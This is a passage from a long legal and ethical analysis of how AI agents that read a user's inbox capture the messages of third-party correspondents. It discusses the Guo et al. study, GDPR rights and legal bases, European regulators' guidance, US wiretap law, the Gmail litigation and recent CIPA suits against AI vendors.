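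Defenders of the agent can answer that almost every new technology breaks existing norms at first. People once kept their letters in a drawer. Now companies store nearly all of their correspondence, and hardly anyone finds this shocking. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a new practice can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. If the agent helps the friend find her flight and answer the woman's email sooner, both of them may be better off.

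That answer works better for some uses of the session record than for others. Reading the inbox to carry out the task is close to what a secretary does. Checking messages for hidden attacks protects the woman too. Keeping a copy for a while to investigate misuse does little for their friendship, but it protects other people, and many senders would probably accept it if someone explained it.

Training is much harder to justify this way. If a provider trains a model on the email, or has a contractor read it to improve the model's answers, the benefits go to the provider and its other customers. The friendship doesn't give the friend authority to agree to that on the woman's behalf. The friend's agreement plausibly covers a capture that the provider uses for the task and soon deletes. It is a weaker justification for short-term storage for safety, and it hardly justifies training at all.

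Providers could fairly point out that they have no interest in the woman herself. Anthropic says that it doesn't use personal data in its training material to contact people, build profiles of them or market to them, and that it doesn't sell the data. This removes one of the more worrying possibilities, but a data breach, a court order or an indiscreet contractor could still expose her message.

### When other people decide

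A careful person can still lose her privacy through someone else's carelessness. Researchers call this interdependent privacy and have studied it extensively on social networks, where one person's photographs and posts reveal things about others. With OpenAI's contact upload, for example, someone who has never shared her own address book can still have her details uploaded by any one friend who has them.

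The risk grows quickly in a group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chat has eleven members and each of the ten besides the woman has a one in ten chance of letting an agent read it. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 25 other members, it is about 93%. Colleagues tend to adopt tools together, which would lower these figures somewhat, but she would still have little control over the outcome.

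The user also has an incentive to agree too readily, because she gets the convenience while much of the risk falls on other people, who may never find out about it. This is a reason to be wary of leaving the decision entirely to her, even if she is considerate.

Communication privacy management, a theory that Guo and colleagues also draw on, gives the recipient more say because it treats someone who receives private information as a co-owner of it. The owners share a boundary around the information, and privacy breaks down when one of them takes it across that boundary without the others' agreement. As a co-owner, the friend has a say in what happens to the email, but she also has obligations to the woman, and she doesn't meet them by clicking "accept" on a provider's terms.

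Perhaps the best defence of the present arrangement is that it is mutual. The woman may use an agent herself, so her friend's messages appear in her sessions too, and each of them accepts a small exposure in return for a useful tool. That could be a fair bargain between people with similar habits and secrets. It is a bad one for someone who doesn't use agents, and worse still for people who have to send unusually sensitive messages, such as social workers or people planning to leave a violent partner.

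The woman could also have used the older method of writing "please keep this to yourself", and her friend would probably have done so. But two days later, when the friend searched her own inbox for a flight, she would have had to realize that the request applied to the search. She may not think of such a search as telling anybody anything.

Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that users will reliably protect other people's privacy. Guo and colleagues cite work in which people strongly resisted being identified in their own information but cared less about identifiers in other people's private records. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that users with positive attitudes towards AI overlooked harmful leaks in an agent's drafts, or accepted them to get a more detailed and useful message.

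### How people judge somebody else's assistant

Guo and colleagues ran an experiment on a situation close to the bystander's, although it concerned what an assistant sends rather than what it reads. They recruited 169 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, in August 2025. Each participant imagined being the sender of a message, its recipient or the person it was about. Some read that the sender was writing the message personally, and others read that the sender's AI assistant was sending it automatically.

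Each participant judged ten scenarios from a pool of 60 in which the sharing already broke ordinary privacy norms. In one, somebody tells a mutual friend about the new daily routine of a woman who survived partner violence. For every scenario, participants accepted or rejected each of nine versions of the message, which varied in detail and in how easily they identified the person. In the mildest version, "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing version included Emily's name, her morning jogs in the park, her support meeting and her first therapy session.

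Participants weren't significantly less accepting overall when an AI assistant was used, but they were more sensitive to identifying details. In a follow-up analysis, recipients were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to accept a message that fully identified a third person if an assistant had sent it. They were 14 to 16 points more likely to accept a detailed message about an unidentified person if it came from an assistant.

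Participants in the bystander's position judged messages about themselves that somebody else was sharing. Whether the sender was a human or an assistant made no significant difference to their judgments in any of the nine versions. Only about 40 of the 169 participants had this role, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that people mind an AI assistant sharing their information more than they mind an indiscreet friend doing so.

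Whether a message identified anyone mattered much more. In the scenarios about someone else's information, estimated acceptance was about 72% for messages that identified nobody. For fully identifying messages, it fell to about 25% among participants with a relatively low need for privacy and about 15% among those with a relatively high one. A screenshot of an inbox is closer to the fully identifying messages, because it shows the woman's name next to her own words.

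The results also suggest that people rarely want an all-or-nothing choice. Participants accepted some versions of a message and rejected others in 72% of cases, and rejected every version in only 13%. For example, a bystander who could set her own terms might let a friend's agent read that someone was ill, but not who.

Participants who imagined sending information about somebody else were about as sensitive to identifying details as those who imagined being that person. Users may therefore have a fair idea of what people in general would mind, which is a reason to leave the decision to them.

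A particular correspondent's objections would be much harder to predict. On average, two participants who judged the same scenario under the same conditions agreed on only 59% of the messages, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Even a user who shares only what she would accept herself will often be wrong about what someone else would accept.

Guo and colleagues didn't ask how people feel about an assistant reading their messages, and their question left out the company behind the assistant. People's views on these may differ from their views on an assistant repeating what it read. The woman might hate the thought of her friend's assistant repeating the diagnosis to an acquaintance, but not care that the software skimmed past it while looking for a flight confirmation. Someone else might trust her friends completely and object only to the company having a copy. The scenarios were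 also hypothetical, and people often give away more in practice than they say they would.

Guo and colleagues argue that an agent's user should not have sole authority over another person's information, especially when the matter is sensitive or the stakes are high. They also think the people affected should be able to tell when an AI has taken over a meaningful part of a communication. They leave open what an agent should do when the people involved want different things.

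## Bystanders' rights under European and British data protection law

The woman with the diagnosis has her own legal rights, whatever terms her friend accepted. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, an organisation has duties to anyone whose personal data it processes, including people who have never been its customers. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU, with mostly the same article numbers.

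The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what EU data protection law means. British courts generally still follow its rulings from before 2021 and may take account of later ones. Regulators' guidance indicates how they are likely to enforce the law, while the opinions of law firms and campaigners are not binding. None of the rulings below involved an AI agent, so applying them to a screenshot of an inbox requires reasoning by analogy.

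### Whether the user is exempt

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person who processes data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)). The EU's Court of Justice read this exemption narrowly in two cases under the law that the GDPR replaced. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had published a web page about her colleagues, and the Court held that she wasn't exempt because an indefinite number of people could read it. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man whose windows had been broken put up a camera that also recorded the footpath and the house opposite. The Court held that he wasn't exempt either, because the camera covered a public space.

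But the Court also said in *Ryneš* that correspondence and keeping an address book are household activities, even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives. Recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, gives the same two examples. The friend was looking for a flight in her own inbox and published nothing, so she is probably exempt. A court would probably hesitate to give every private user of an assistant legal duties to all her correspondents, even though she also sent other people's messages to a company that may train on them, which arguably goes well beyond keeping an address book.

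Smart glasses raise a similar question. *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*, an analysis by the law firm Noerr, treats the household exemption as central. Poland's data protection authority, UODO, tells wearers that the GDPR covers any use beyond purely personal or household purposes. Glasses are more like the camera in *Ryneš* than an inbox is, because they record strangers in the street, so a strict ruling on glasses wouldn't necessarily affect the friend.

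The household exemption doesn't cover work. A plumber whose agent answers customers has duties under the GDPR even if he works alone and pays for a personal subscription. If he uses one inbox for customers and family, he probably loses the exemption at least for the customers' messages.

The provider can't use the household exemption. Recital 18 states that the GDPR applies to those who provide the means for household processing. Recitals don't create duties by themselves, but Article 2(2)(c) leads to the same result because it exempts only natural persons.

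### Who is responsible at each stage

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how data is processed. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. One session can have different controllers at different stages. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that an online shop with a Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and sending visitors' data, but not for what Facebook did with it later.

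The roles in an agent session probably look like this:

| Stage | Personal account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the task | Provider; a private user is probably exempt | Employer, with the provider as processor |
| Safety review | Provider | Provider, at least where it sets the rules itself |
| Training | Provider | None by default; if the employer opts in, the provider, with the employer responsible for sharing the data |

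For personal accounts, OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland as the controller for people living in the European Economic Area or Switzerland (policy updated 24 August 2026). For everyone else, including people in Britain, it names a company in San Francisco. OpenAI addresses the policy to "you", so it is unclear whether the responsible company depends on where the user lives or where the bystander lives. If the Irish company is the controller for the session, the GDPR applies wherever the bystander lives. If the user lives in Chicago and the bystander in Berlin, the bystander may have no GDPR rights over the session, because the American company is serving somebody outside the EU.

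For business accounts, the Spanish regulator AEPD says in its guidance for organisations, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), that a company supplying an agent as a service is normally the customer's processor. The AEPD treats reuse of the data for retraining or security separately, and says it may be lawful but the customer has to check.

Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes itself counts as a controller for that processing. Anthropic's rule for Covered Models seems to make it a controller, since Anthropic decides that the prompts must be kept and why. Anthropic could reply that the customer agrees to this by choosing the model. The contract may support that view, but the parties' roles depend more on who actually makes the decision than on what the contract calls each party.

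OpenAI's privacy policy doesn't cover content it handles for business customers. That content is governed by agreements that a bystander normally can't see, so a client whose email appears in a business customer's session should first contact the company she wrote to. If an employee used a personal subscription instead, the employer may not know about the session and may have a data breach to deal with. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* reports that the Dutch regulator has seen more reports of breaches caused by workplace chatbots.

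### A legal basis for keeping the email

A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 to process personal data. OpenAI relies on its contract "with you" to process prompts and other content. That basis works for the friend but not for the woman, because it covers only contracts to which the person concerned is a party, and she has no contract with OpenAI. She hasn't consented either. The most realistic basis for processing her data is legitimate interests, which OpenAI already cites for preventing misuse and for training.

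The legitimate interests basis has three conditions. The controller or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's own interests and rights must not override it. For example, a provider that relies on this basis to keep an ordinary email with nothing sensitive in it for 30 days, in case it has to investigate misuse, must meet all three conditions.

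Safety is easy to defend as a purpose. Recital 47 of the GDPR gives fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest, and recital 49 does the same for network security. But the provider has to specify what "safety" covers, because a purpose that also included making the model more helpful would be too vague to test.

Necessity is harder, because the provider has to consider whether less data would do. The AEPD gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. A provider could similarly keep the user's instructions and the agent's actions but mask the correspondents' names.

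The provider has a good reason to keep the full text briefly, because it doesn't know in advance which email hides an attack or which correspondent is the victim of a fraud. That reason is less convincing for the two years that Anthropic may keep a flagged session, since a reviewer would normally need far less time to work out which messages matter.

The balancing test depends heavily on what the sender could reasonably expect. She probably expects a mail service to scan her email for spam, but not an AI company to keep a copy. The copy may do her little harm if nobody opens it, though, and she benefits when providers stop fraud. Storing it for 30 days with restricted access and reliable deletion would probably pass the test, but storing it unmasked for two years might not, especially if the flag had nothing to do with her.

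Providers can justify some of this work more easily in Britain. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced "recognised" legitimate interests, including preventing and investigating crime, for which a controller doesn't need to carry out the balancing test. The processing must still be necessary, and many breaches of a provider's usage policy aren't crimes.

Training on bystanders' data is harder to justify. In *KNLTB* (2024), a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate, but pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. An AI provider can't easily ask bystanders for permission, but it can exclude their messages from its training data.

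The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has published draft guidance on a related practice, web scraping. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover data that companies collect from public web pages to train models, often without the people concerned knowing. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, controllers that filter or pseudonymise data and offer opt-outs are much more likely to pass the balancing test. Capturing an email in a private inbox should be harder to justify than scraping a public page, because the email's author never published it.

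### The diagnosis is health data

Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data and other sensitive categories unless a listed exception applies. The woman's subject line almost certainly counts as health data. In *Lindqvist*, the Court held that health data included a remark that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds.

The prohibition on processing sensitive data may extend to the whole screenshot. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court held that when a company collects data together and can't separate the items at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. A screenshot of 25 subject lines, one of which names an illness, fits that description well.

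The available exceptions include explicit consent, information the person has clearly made public, legal claims, and substantial public interest under EU or national law. They don't include legitimate interests. Telling one friend about an illness doesn't make it public. A provider could rely on the legal claims exception if it needed the screenshot as evidence in a particular case, but not to keep every screenshot in case a dispute arises.

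The provider's best argument comes from *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), which concerned search engines. The Court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and mainly when somebody asks it to remove a link. A provider could argue that it can't know about the diagnosis before the agent opens the inbox, and that it should only have to act once it finds out.

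The EDPB is cautious about extending that reasoning to scraping. According to an EDPB notice reproduced by Europrivacy, there is no general exemption from Article 9, and each case needs its own assessment. Reed Smith reads the draft as tolerating incidental collection of sensitive data only if the company has concrete safeguards before, during and after training. An agent's provider is also in a weaker position than a search engine, which links to pages that others have already published.

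A very strict reading would also make ordinary email services unlawful, because they store millions of diagnoses without explicit consent from the people concerned. Few people would accept that result, and a court would probably look for an interpretation that lets such services operate. It could more easily extend that interpretation to an agent that passes over a diagnosis in a subject line while looking for a flight than to a company that trains a model on that subject line.

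British law has an additional condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, if there is a substantial public interest. It could cover reviewing a suspected fraud that involves a victim's medical details, but it would be much harder to use for storing everyone's inbox screenshots as a precaution.

### Telling people whose data came from someone else

Under Article 14, a controller that gets personal data from a source other than the person it is about must tell that person who the controller is, why it has the data, where the data came from and what rights she has. It must normally do so within a month. The woman's email reached the provider through her friend's inbox, so Article 14 should apply to her.

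The provider doesn't have to inform each bystander individually if that is impossible or would involve disproportionate effort. Recital 62 mentions the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards as factors to consider. In the invented example of the tenant, the screenshots taken during one reply to a landlord captured 34 bystanders. To notify them all, the provider would have to extract their names, find any addresses that weren't on screen, and write to people who might mistake the message for a scam. The messages would also reveal that the tenant uses an agent.

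Having to notify a large number of people doesn't always excuse a company from doing so, however. In 2019, the Polish regulator fined Bisnode, a business information company, for not individually informing about six million people whose details it had taken from public registers. Bisnode had emailed about 90,000 people and posted a notice on its website for the rest, although it had postal addresses or telephone numbers for many of them. More than 12,000 of the people it emailed objected, which suggests that notice can make a difference. A Warsaw court later upheld the duty to inform people still in business but set the fine aside.

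Bisnode's business was collecting and selling those details. An agent's provider captures correspondents' data incidentally and often lacks reliable contact details for them, so it has a better case for the exception. The exception would probably excuse it from notifying each person individually, at least if it keeps the data only briefly and limits who can see it.

Even under the exception, the provider must protect people's rights and interests, including by making the information public. In a useful notice, the provider would explain that agent sessions can capture other people's messages, how long it keeps them, and how to object. Anthropic's policy for non-users comes closest, though it leaves out agent screenshots. OpenAI has a separate explanation for people without accounts whose details appear in an uploaded address book, so it could presumably write one for people who appear in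 an inbox.

An employer has less excuse for not informing its clients or patients, because it usually knows how to contact them. The AEPD says an organisation must adequately inform both the users and the people the data concerns if its agent sends personal data to another company's generative AI service. The organisation could do this in its ordinary privacy notice, but a vague reference to software suppliers might not be enough.

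### Finding one person in another person's account

Under Article 15, a bystander can ask a provider whether it has their data and request a copy. Article 17 lets them demand erasure in some circumstances, such as when the provider no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. They can also object under Article 21 to processing based on legitimate interests. The provider must then stop that processing unless it has compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for legal claims.

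A bystander whose data appears in a screenshot from a friend's session may struggle to use any of these rights because providers organise sessions by user. OpenAI's deletion tools are in the user's account. People who can't use them can submit a request at privacy.openai.com or write to dsar@openai.com, and the policy doesn't bar people without an account from doing so. But if the bystander gives only a name and email address, OpenAI may find nothing, because the screenshot is in the friend's chat.

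Under Article 11, a controller that doesn't need to identify a bystander for its own purposes doesn't have to collect or keep extra information just to answer her requests. If it can show that it can't identify her, it can refuse access and erasure, unless she provides information that makes identification possible. Her right to object isn't among the rights that Article 11 suspends, but it is hard to act on an objection without finding the data.

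This rule is sensible because an index of every bystander in every inbox would be more dangerous than the scattered screenshots. But it doesn't allow a provider to dismiss every request from a non-user. The woman could supply her friend's account address, the date of the session and the subject line, and send the request from the address she used for the original email. With those details, the provider may be able to find the screenshot by opening one session.

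Unless her friend tells her about the session, she won't have most of that information. Without it, the provider would have to search millions of sessions, including text inside images. British law expressly limits the duty to a "reasonable and proportionate" search, and a provider could probably refuse to search that widely.

Even a successful search creates a privacy problem for the friend, because confirming that the woman appears in a session reveals that the friend uses the agent and roughly what the friend did with it. An abusive former husband could use the same procedure to check whether his ex-wife had asked an assistant about him. Article 15(4) protects the rights of others when a controller provides a copy, so the provider should send the woman only the part that concerns her, and sometimes should withhold that part too. Most of this difficulty disappears if the friend agrees to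 the disclosure.

The provider could also erase the woman's data without deleting the whole session. For example, blurring one line of the screenshot would leave the friend's flight search intact. The AEPD says organisations should design an agent's memory and logs so that people can exercise their rights, and warns that the logs may contain data on people the organisation had no reason to include.

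The woman might also want to know whether a reviewer has read her email. In *Pankki S* (2023), a Finnish customer asked who at his bank had looked at his records. The Court held that he could learn when and why staff had consulted them, but normally not the employees' names. The access logs that providers describe could therefore help a bystander who can identify the session.

A provider has a month to answer a bystander's request, and can take two more months if the request is complex. By then, it may have deleted a copy that it keeps for only 30 days. An erasure request can also add to the data held about the bystander, because OpenAI keeps an audit record of these requests to show that it has complied.

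A bystander's quickest solution is usually to ask the person who ran the session to delete it, which starts the provider's deletion period but doesn't remove every copy. If the provider refuses a valid request, the bystander can complain to a data protection regulator for free.

### What regulators have said about agents

The British regulator, the ICO, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. The new risks it lists include unclear controller and processor roles, agents that process more personal information than a task needs, and unintended use of sensitive data. The ICO also warns that complex systems make it harder for people to exercise their rights. All of these could apply to the woman's email. But the report is explicitly not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes.

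The Dutch authority was more direct when it warned on 12 February 2026 about OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and similar systems. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse* reports that it warned of data breaches and account takeovers because users give such agents full access to their email, files and programs. These dangers also affect the people users correspond with, but the warning was mainly about security, and an agent can capture a friend's diagnosis without any breach.

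The AEPD's guidance of the same month deals more directly with bystanders. The AEPD warns that because agents take information from whatever they can reach, they may process data about people the organisation didn't mean to include. The guidance doesn't cover domestic use, though the AEPD notes that such use may still have legal implications. It is therefore more useful to a clinic's patients than to someone who writes to a friend who uses an agent at home.

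In July 2026, the French data protection regulator (CNIL) and a national advisory council on AI (CIANum) published *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*. They argue that agents strain several GDPR principles, including limits on how much data a controller uses and how long it keeps that data. They also say that a person may not know which agent collected her information, where it went or which controller to ask. The note is mostly about users losing control of their own data, but this difficulty is greater for a bystander, who may not know that an agent was involved at all. CNIL and CIANum don't think the GDPR's principles are out of date, and they point out that the EU's AI Act has no specific rules for agents.

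The EDPB's scraping guidelines cover a different activity and are still a draft. The consultation on them closed on 30 October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may soon make it easier for providers to justify using bystanders' data. On 21 October 2026, member states agreed their negotiating position on a package of changes to EU digital law, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament would start only after its members agreed their own position. For now, the GDPR still applies unchanged, and the changes wouldn't automatically apply in Britain.

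The most important proposal for bystanders is Article 88bis, on personal data and AI. Most of the criticism comes from noyb, an Austrian privacy group. According to noyb, as reported in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the law would presume that companies training or using AI have an overriding legitimate interest, so they wouldn't need consent, even from people who were never their customers. If noyb is right, a provider would have much less to prove before training on emails that other people sent to its users.

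The proposal refers to the right to object under Article 21 and the duty to take protective measures under Article 24. Critics say this adds nothing, since both already apply. For the woman, a right to object would be a poor substitute for the balancing test, because she can't object if she doesn't know about the session.

Member states also support an exception for sensitive data used in developing and operating AI systems, with added safeguards. Slaughter and May describe it as a possible legal basis for sensitive data that remains in AI systems despite efforts to remove it. This could resolve much of the uncertainty about the diagnosis in the provider's favour. Her remaining protection would depend on whether the final text required the provider to look for such data and remove it.

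Sources disagree on whether the package narrows the definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition, while noyb says the package would put many pseudonymous identifiers outside the GDPR. Both could be partly right, because the Council would keep the definition but add an article on when pseudonymised data counts as personal.

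Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) links that article to *EDPS v SRB* (2025), in which the Court held that the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic way of identifying anyone. A contractor who sees a screenshot with every identifying detail masked might therefore not be handling personal data. But if the provider removes only the user's account number and leaves the woman's name beside her diagnosis, the screenshot still identifies her.

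The Council also wants to make it easier to refuse excessive requests, including when a controller can show "an abusive intention". Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the controller. One request from a worried correspondent shouldn't meet that description, but if thousands of people sent the same form to an AI company as part of a campaign, there might be arguments about whether their requests did.

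## Bystanders and interception law in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. An American bystander who wanted to sue over an agent session would probably start with wiretapping laws, which protect everyone in a conversation, including people who never accepted a company's terms. But these laws mainly protect messages in transit, and an agent usually reads messages after they arrive.

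### An email that has already arrived

Congress passed the federal Wiretap Act in 1968 and extended it to electronic messages in 1986. Its main ban, on intentionally intercepting a communication, is in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). Offenders face up to five years in prison, and victims can sue for damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview of the law, *Privacy*.

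If the woman with the diagnosis sued the provider of her friend's agent, she could easily show that the agent captured the contents of her email. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, contents include any information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning", so a subject line that names an illness should count. Her name alone probably wouldn't count, because Congress removed the identity of the parties from the definition in 1986.

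An interception would be much harder to show. The definition requires somebody to acquire the contents with a device, and courts generally apply it to messages in transit, not stored ones. Her email had been in her friend's inbox for two days when the agent opened the list of messages.

The text travelled again during the session, first from the mail service to the browser and then to the provider in a screenshot. These new transmissions wouldn't help her much, because her friend's browser requested the first and the provider was the intended recipient of the second. The Stored Communications Act, a separate federal law against unauthorised access to stored messages, wouldn't help her much either, because the friend is entitled to open her own inbox.

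Even if a court found an interception, the friend's consent would usually defeat the claim. Under the Wiretap Act, one party to a communication can consent for everyone, unless the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The friend is a party to the email because she received it, and she consented by telling the agent to search her inbox. By the same rule, one member of a group chat can let an agent read it even if the other ten object.

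This defence has weak points. A husband who sends an agent into his wife's mailbox isn't a party to her correspondence and can't consent on behalf of anyone who is. Consent can also be limited, so the friend's request for a search may not cover using the data for training.

Whether an agent captures a communication during or after transmission could also matter. OpenAI's agent can start a task when a new Gmail message arrives, but by then the mail service has probably delivered it. An agent that transcribes a meeting while people are talking is much closer to a wiretap, though the federal claim would still fail if one participant had validly agreed to the transcription.

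The exception for crimes and civil wrongs probably wouldn't help many plaintiffs. The woman would need evidence that the provider captured her message to do something wrongful with it. Capturing it to carry out a task or check for attacks doesn't fit that description well.

### The Gmail cases

The closest American precedent is a series of lawsuits over Gmail that began in November 2010. Google's software scanned emails to choose advertisements and, according to the plaintiffs, to build profiles of Gmail users. Seven lawsuits ended up before Judge Lucy Koh in San Jose as *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation*. The plaintiffs sued under the Wiretap Act and the laws of California, Maryland, Florida and Pennsylvania.

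Some of the plaintiffs had email accounts that ran on Gmail. Others used different mail services and had only exchanged messages with Gmail users. This second group hadn't accepted any of Google's terms, so they were in much the same position as the bystanders in an agent session.

Google asked Koh to dismiss the case, arguing that scanning was part of its ordinary business and that everyone had consented. The Wiretap Act exempts equipment that a communication provider uses in the ordinary course of its business. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2013), Koh limited this exemption to scanning that helped deliver email or was incidental to delivery, which excluded scanning for advertising. She thought some other features, such as spam control, might qualify.

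Koh also rejected the argument that Gmail users had consented by accepting Google's terms. In her view, a clause that let Google screen for objectionable material didn't tell users that the company would read their mail to build profiles, so accepting the clause wasn't consent to profiling.

For people without Gmail accounts, Google argued that anyone who uses email knows that software processes it. The cases Google cited had established only that senders accept that the recipient will have a record of the message and may give it to the police. None covered interception by another company. Koh wrote that Google's theory "would eviscerate the rule against interception".

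The judge did dismiss a claim under a California provision on confidential communications, reasoning that the recipient of an email has a written copy and can easily pass it on. The other California claim survived. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that Google had broken the law.

The plaintiffs then asked to bring a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position, which was probably the only practical way to pursue claims too small for most people to litigate alone. Koh refused in her *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2014), and the main problem was again consent.

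Google had described its advertising in help pages, blog posts and a "Why this ad?" link beside the advertisements, among other places, and newspapers had covered the scanning. According to Taft's *Gmail Data Privacy Class Done In By Predominance*, a law firm's analysis, the news coverage was especially important because people without Gmail accounts could have read it. Someone who knew about the scanning and still wrote to a Gmail user might have consented to it. Koh would have had to find out what each person knew, which would "overwhelm any common questions", according to ArentFox Schiff's *That Well-Timed Ad Wasn’t Coincidental, Grandma*. In the *Marquis Class Certification Opinion*, a Massachusetts judge also refused to certify a class in a separate Gmail case.

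Daniel Matera, a San Francisco resident who said he had never had a Gmail account, filed another suit in September 2015. *Matera v. Google* focused on people without Gmail accounts, and Koh again refused to dismiss. In late 2016 the parties proposed a settlement under which Google would stop scanning emails for advertising before they reached the inbox. Each of the two named plaintiffs would get $2,000, Tassin (2016) reported. Other class members would get no money but could still sue for damages.

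Koh rejected that settlement in March 2017. She complained that the notice to the class didn't clearly disclose that Google scanned non-users' emails to profile Gmail users (Fortune, 2017). In the revised settlement, Google promised technical changes to keep certain scanning separate from advertising, but class members still received no money (Bucher, 2017).

Koh gave the revised settlement final approval on 9 February 2018. It barred Google from processing email content for advertising before delivery, as MLex's *Judge grants final approval to second settlement in Gmail privacy case* (2018) reported. Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' law firm, calls it a "$2.2 million settlement" in *Google Message Scanning*. That sum matches the lawyers' fees requested under the first version, according to JURIST's *Federal judge rejects Google e-mail scanning settlement* (2017), and was not compensation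 for the people whose emails Google had scanned.

### From Gmail to agents

Koh's reasoning about senders applies well to agents. The woman didn't consent to a provider reading her diagnosis just by writing to someone who uses an agent. Koh also insisted on separate consent for separate uses, which helps bystanders because a provider can't assume that a user who wants help with her inbox has agreed to every later use of what is in it. But today's providers are more explicit about training than Google was about profiling, so they would have a better defence on that point.

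The class-certification ruling would probably help providers. Newspapers now often write about AI that reads email, so a provider could ask what each correspondent had read and when. The case would also require finding out which people appeared in which sessions, a problem that barely arose with Gmail because Google scanned mail routinely.

But an agent usually reads email at a later stage. The plaintiffs accused Google of scanning messages on the way to the inbox, and the settlement restricted what it could do before delivery. The 2016 version expressly left Google free to use an email for advertising once it had reached the inbox, which is where an agent normally finds it.

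Gmail users also hadn't asked Google to profile them, whereas the friend asked the agent to search. The woman can therefore rely on the Gmail cases if the provider claims that she consented. But those cases don't overcome her friend's consent under federal law, or the fact that the email had already arrived.

### California and the vendor test

Under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, the friend's consent may not be enough. Section 631 of the 1967 Act prohibits wiretapping and attempts to learn the contents of a communication in transit. Section 632 prohibits eavesdropping on or recording a confidential communication unless all parties consent. A successful plaintiff can claim $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss, which helps explain why so many of these suits are filed in California. Florida, Maryland and Pennsylvania also require all parties' consent.

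The woman's claim would still be weakened because her email had been delivered, and Koh's ruling on confidentiality would make section 632 difficult to use. A claim over an agent that listens to a live conversation would be easier to make. If one person in a video call lets an agent transcribe it, the others could argue under California law that the provider needed their consent too.

The provider could respond that it wasn't a separate listener. A person can't eavesdrop on her own conversation, and using a tape recorder to take notes doesn't make its manufacturer a participant, though recording a confidential call without telling the others may still be illegal. American judges disagree about when an AI company is more like the tape recorder and when it is more like a separate listener. *Extension Vs. Capability* (National Law Review, 2025) describes two tests. The extension test treats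 a vendor as the customer's tool unless it actually uses the data for its own purposes, while the capability test treats it as a separate listener if it could use the data that way.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, Misael Ambriz alleged that Google used its Cloud Contact Center AI to listen to his call to Verizon's customer service line. The product can talk to callers itself and can send a transcript to a human agent. The court dismissed his first complaint under an exemption for telephone companies and their agents, but let him amend it.

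On 10 February 2025, the court allowed the revised case to continue. Google argued that it didn't train its models on the calls unless its business customers agreed. The judge considered it enough that Google was capable of using the data to improve its models, whether or not it did (Goodwin, 2025). She also thought it illogical for Google to reserve a right in its terms to do something it couldn't do, according to Top Class Actions (2025).

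Other California judges have since applied the capability test. In August 2025, one let a case proceed over an AI assistant that takes pizza orders by phone, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). In November, another did the same in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about software that analyses customer calls. Farley and Saladrigas (2026) note in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* that the plaintiffs there alleged actual use as well as capability. These are all rulings by trial judges on whether a case may continue, and other judges needn't follow them.

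A provider that trains on personal sessions would probably fail both tests. One that leaves a business customer's data out of training unless the customer opts in might pass the extension test but fail the capability test, since Google described much the same arrangement in *Ambriz*. Zero data retention would give the provider a better argument, because it can't train on data it no longer has. The exceptions for flagged content would weaken that argument, and a plaintiff could also claim that the provider keeps such content for its own purposes.

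The capability test suits bystanders because they can't see what a company does with their words. But almost any online service could technically use what it processes, so a company that promises not to train on calls may fare no better under the test than one that trains on all of them. If courts gave weight to an enforceable limit on use, companies would have a reason to adopt one.

### Suits over newer AI tools

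The lawsuit closest to an agent reading an inbox is *Thele v. Google*. The plaintiffs alleged that around 10 October 2025 Google switched on Gemini features for Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts without asking users. A federal judge dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

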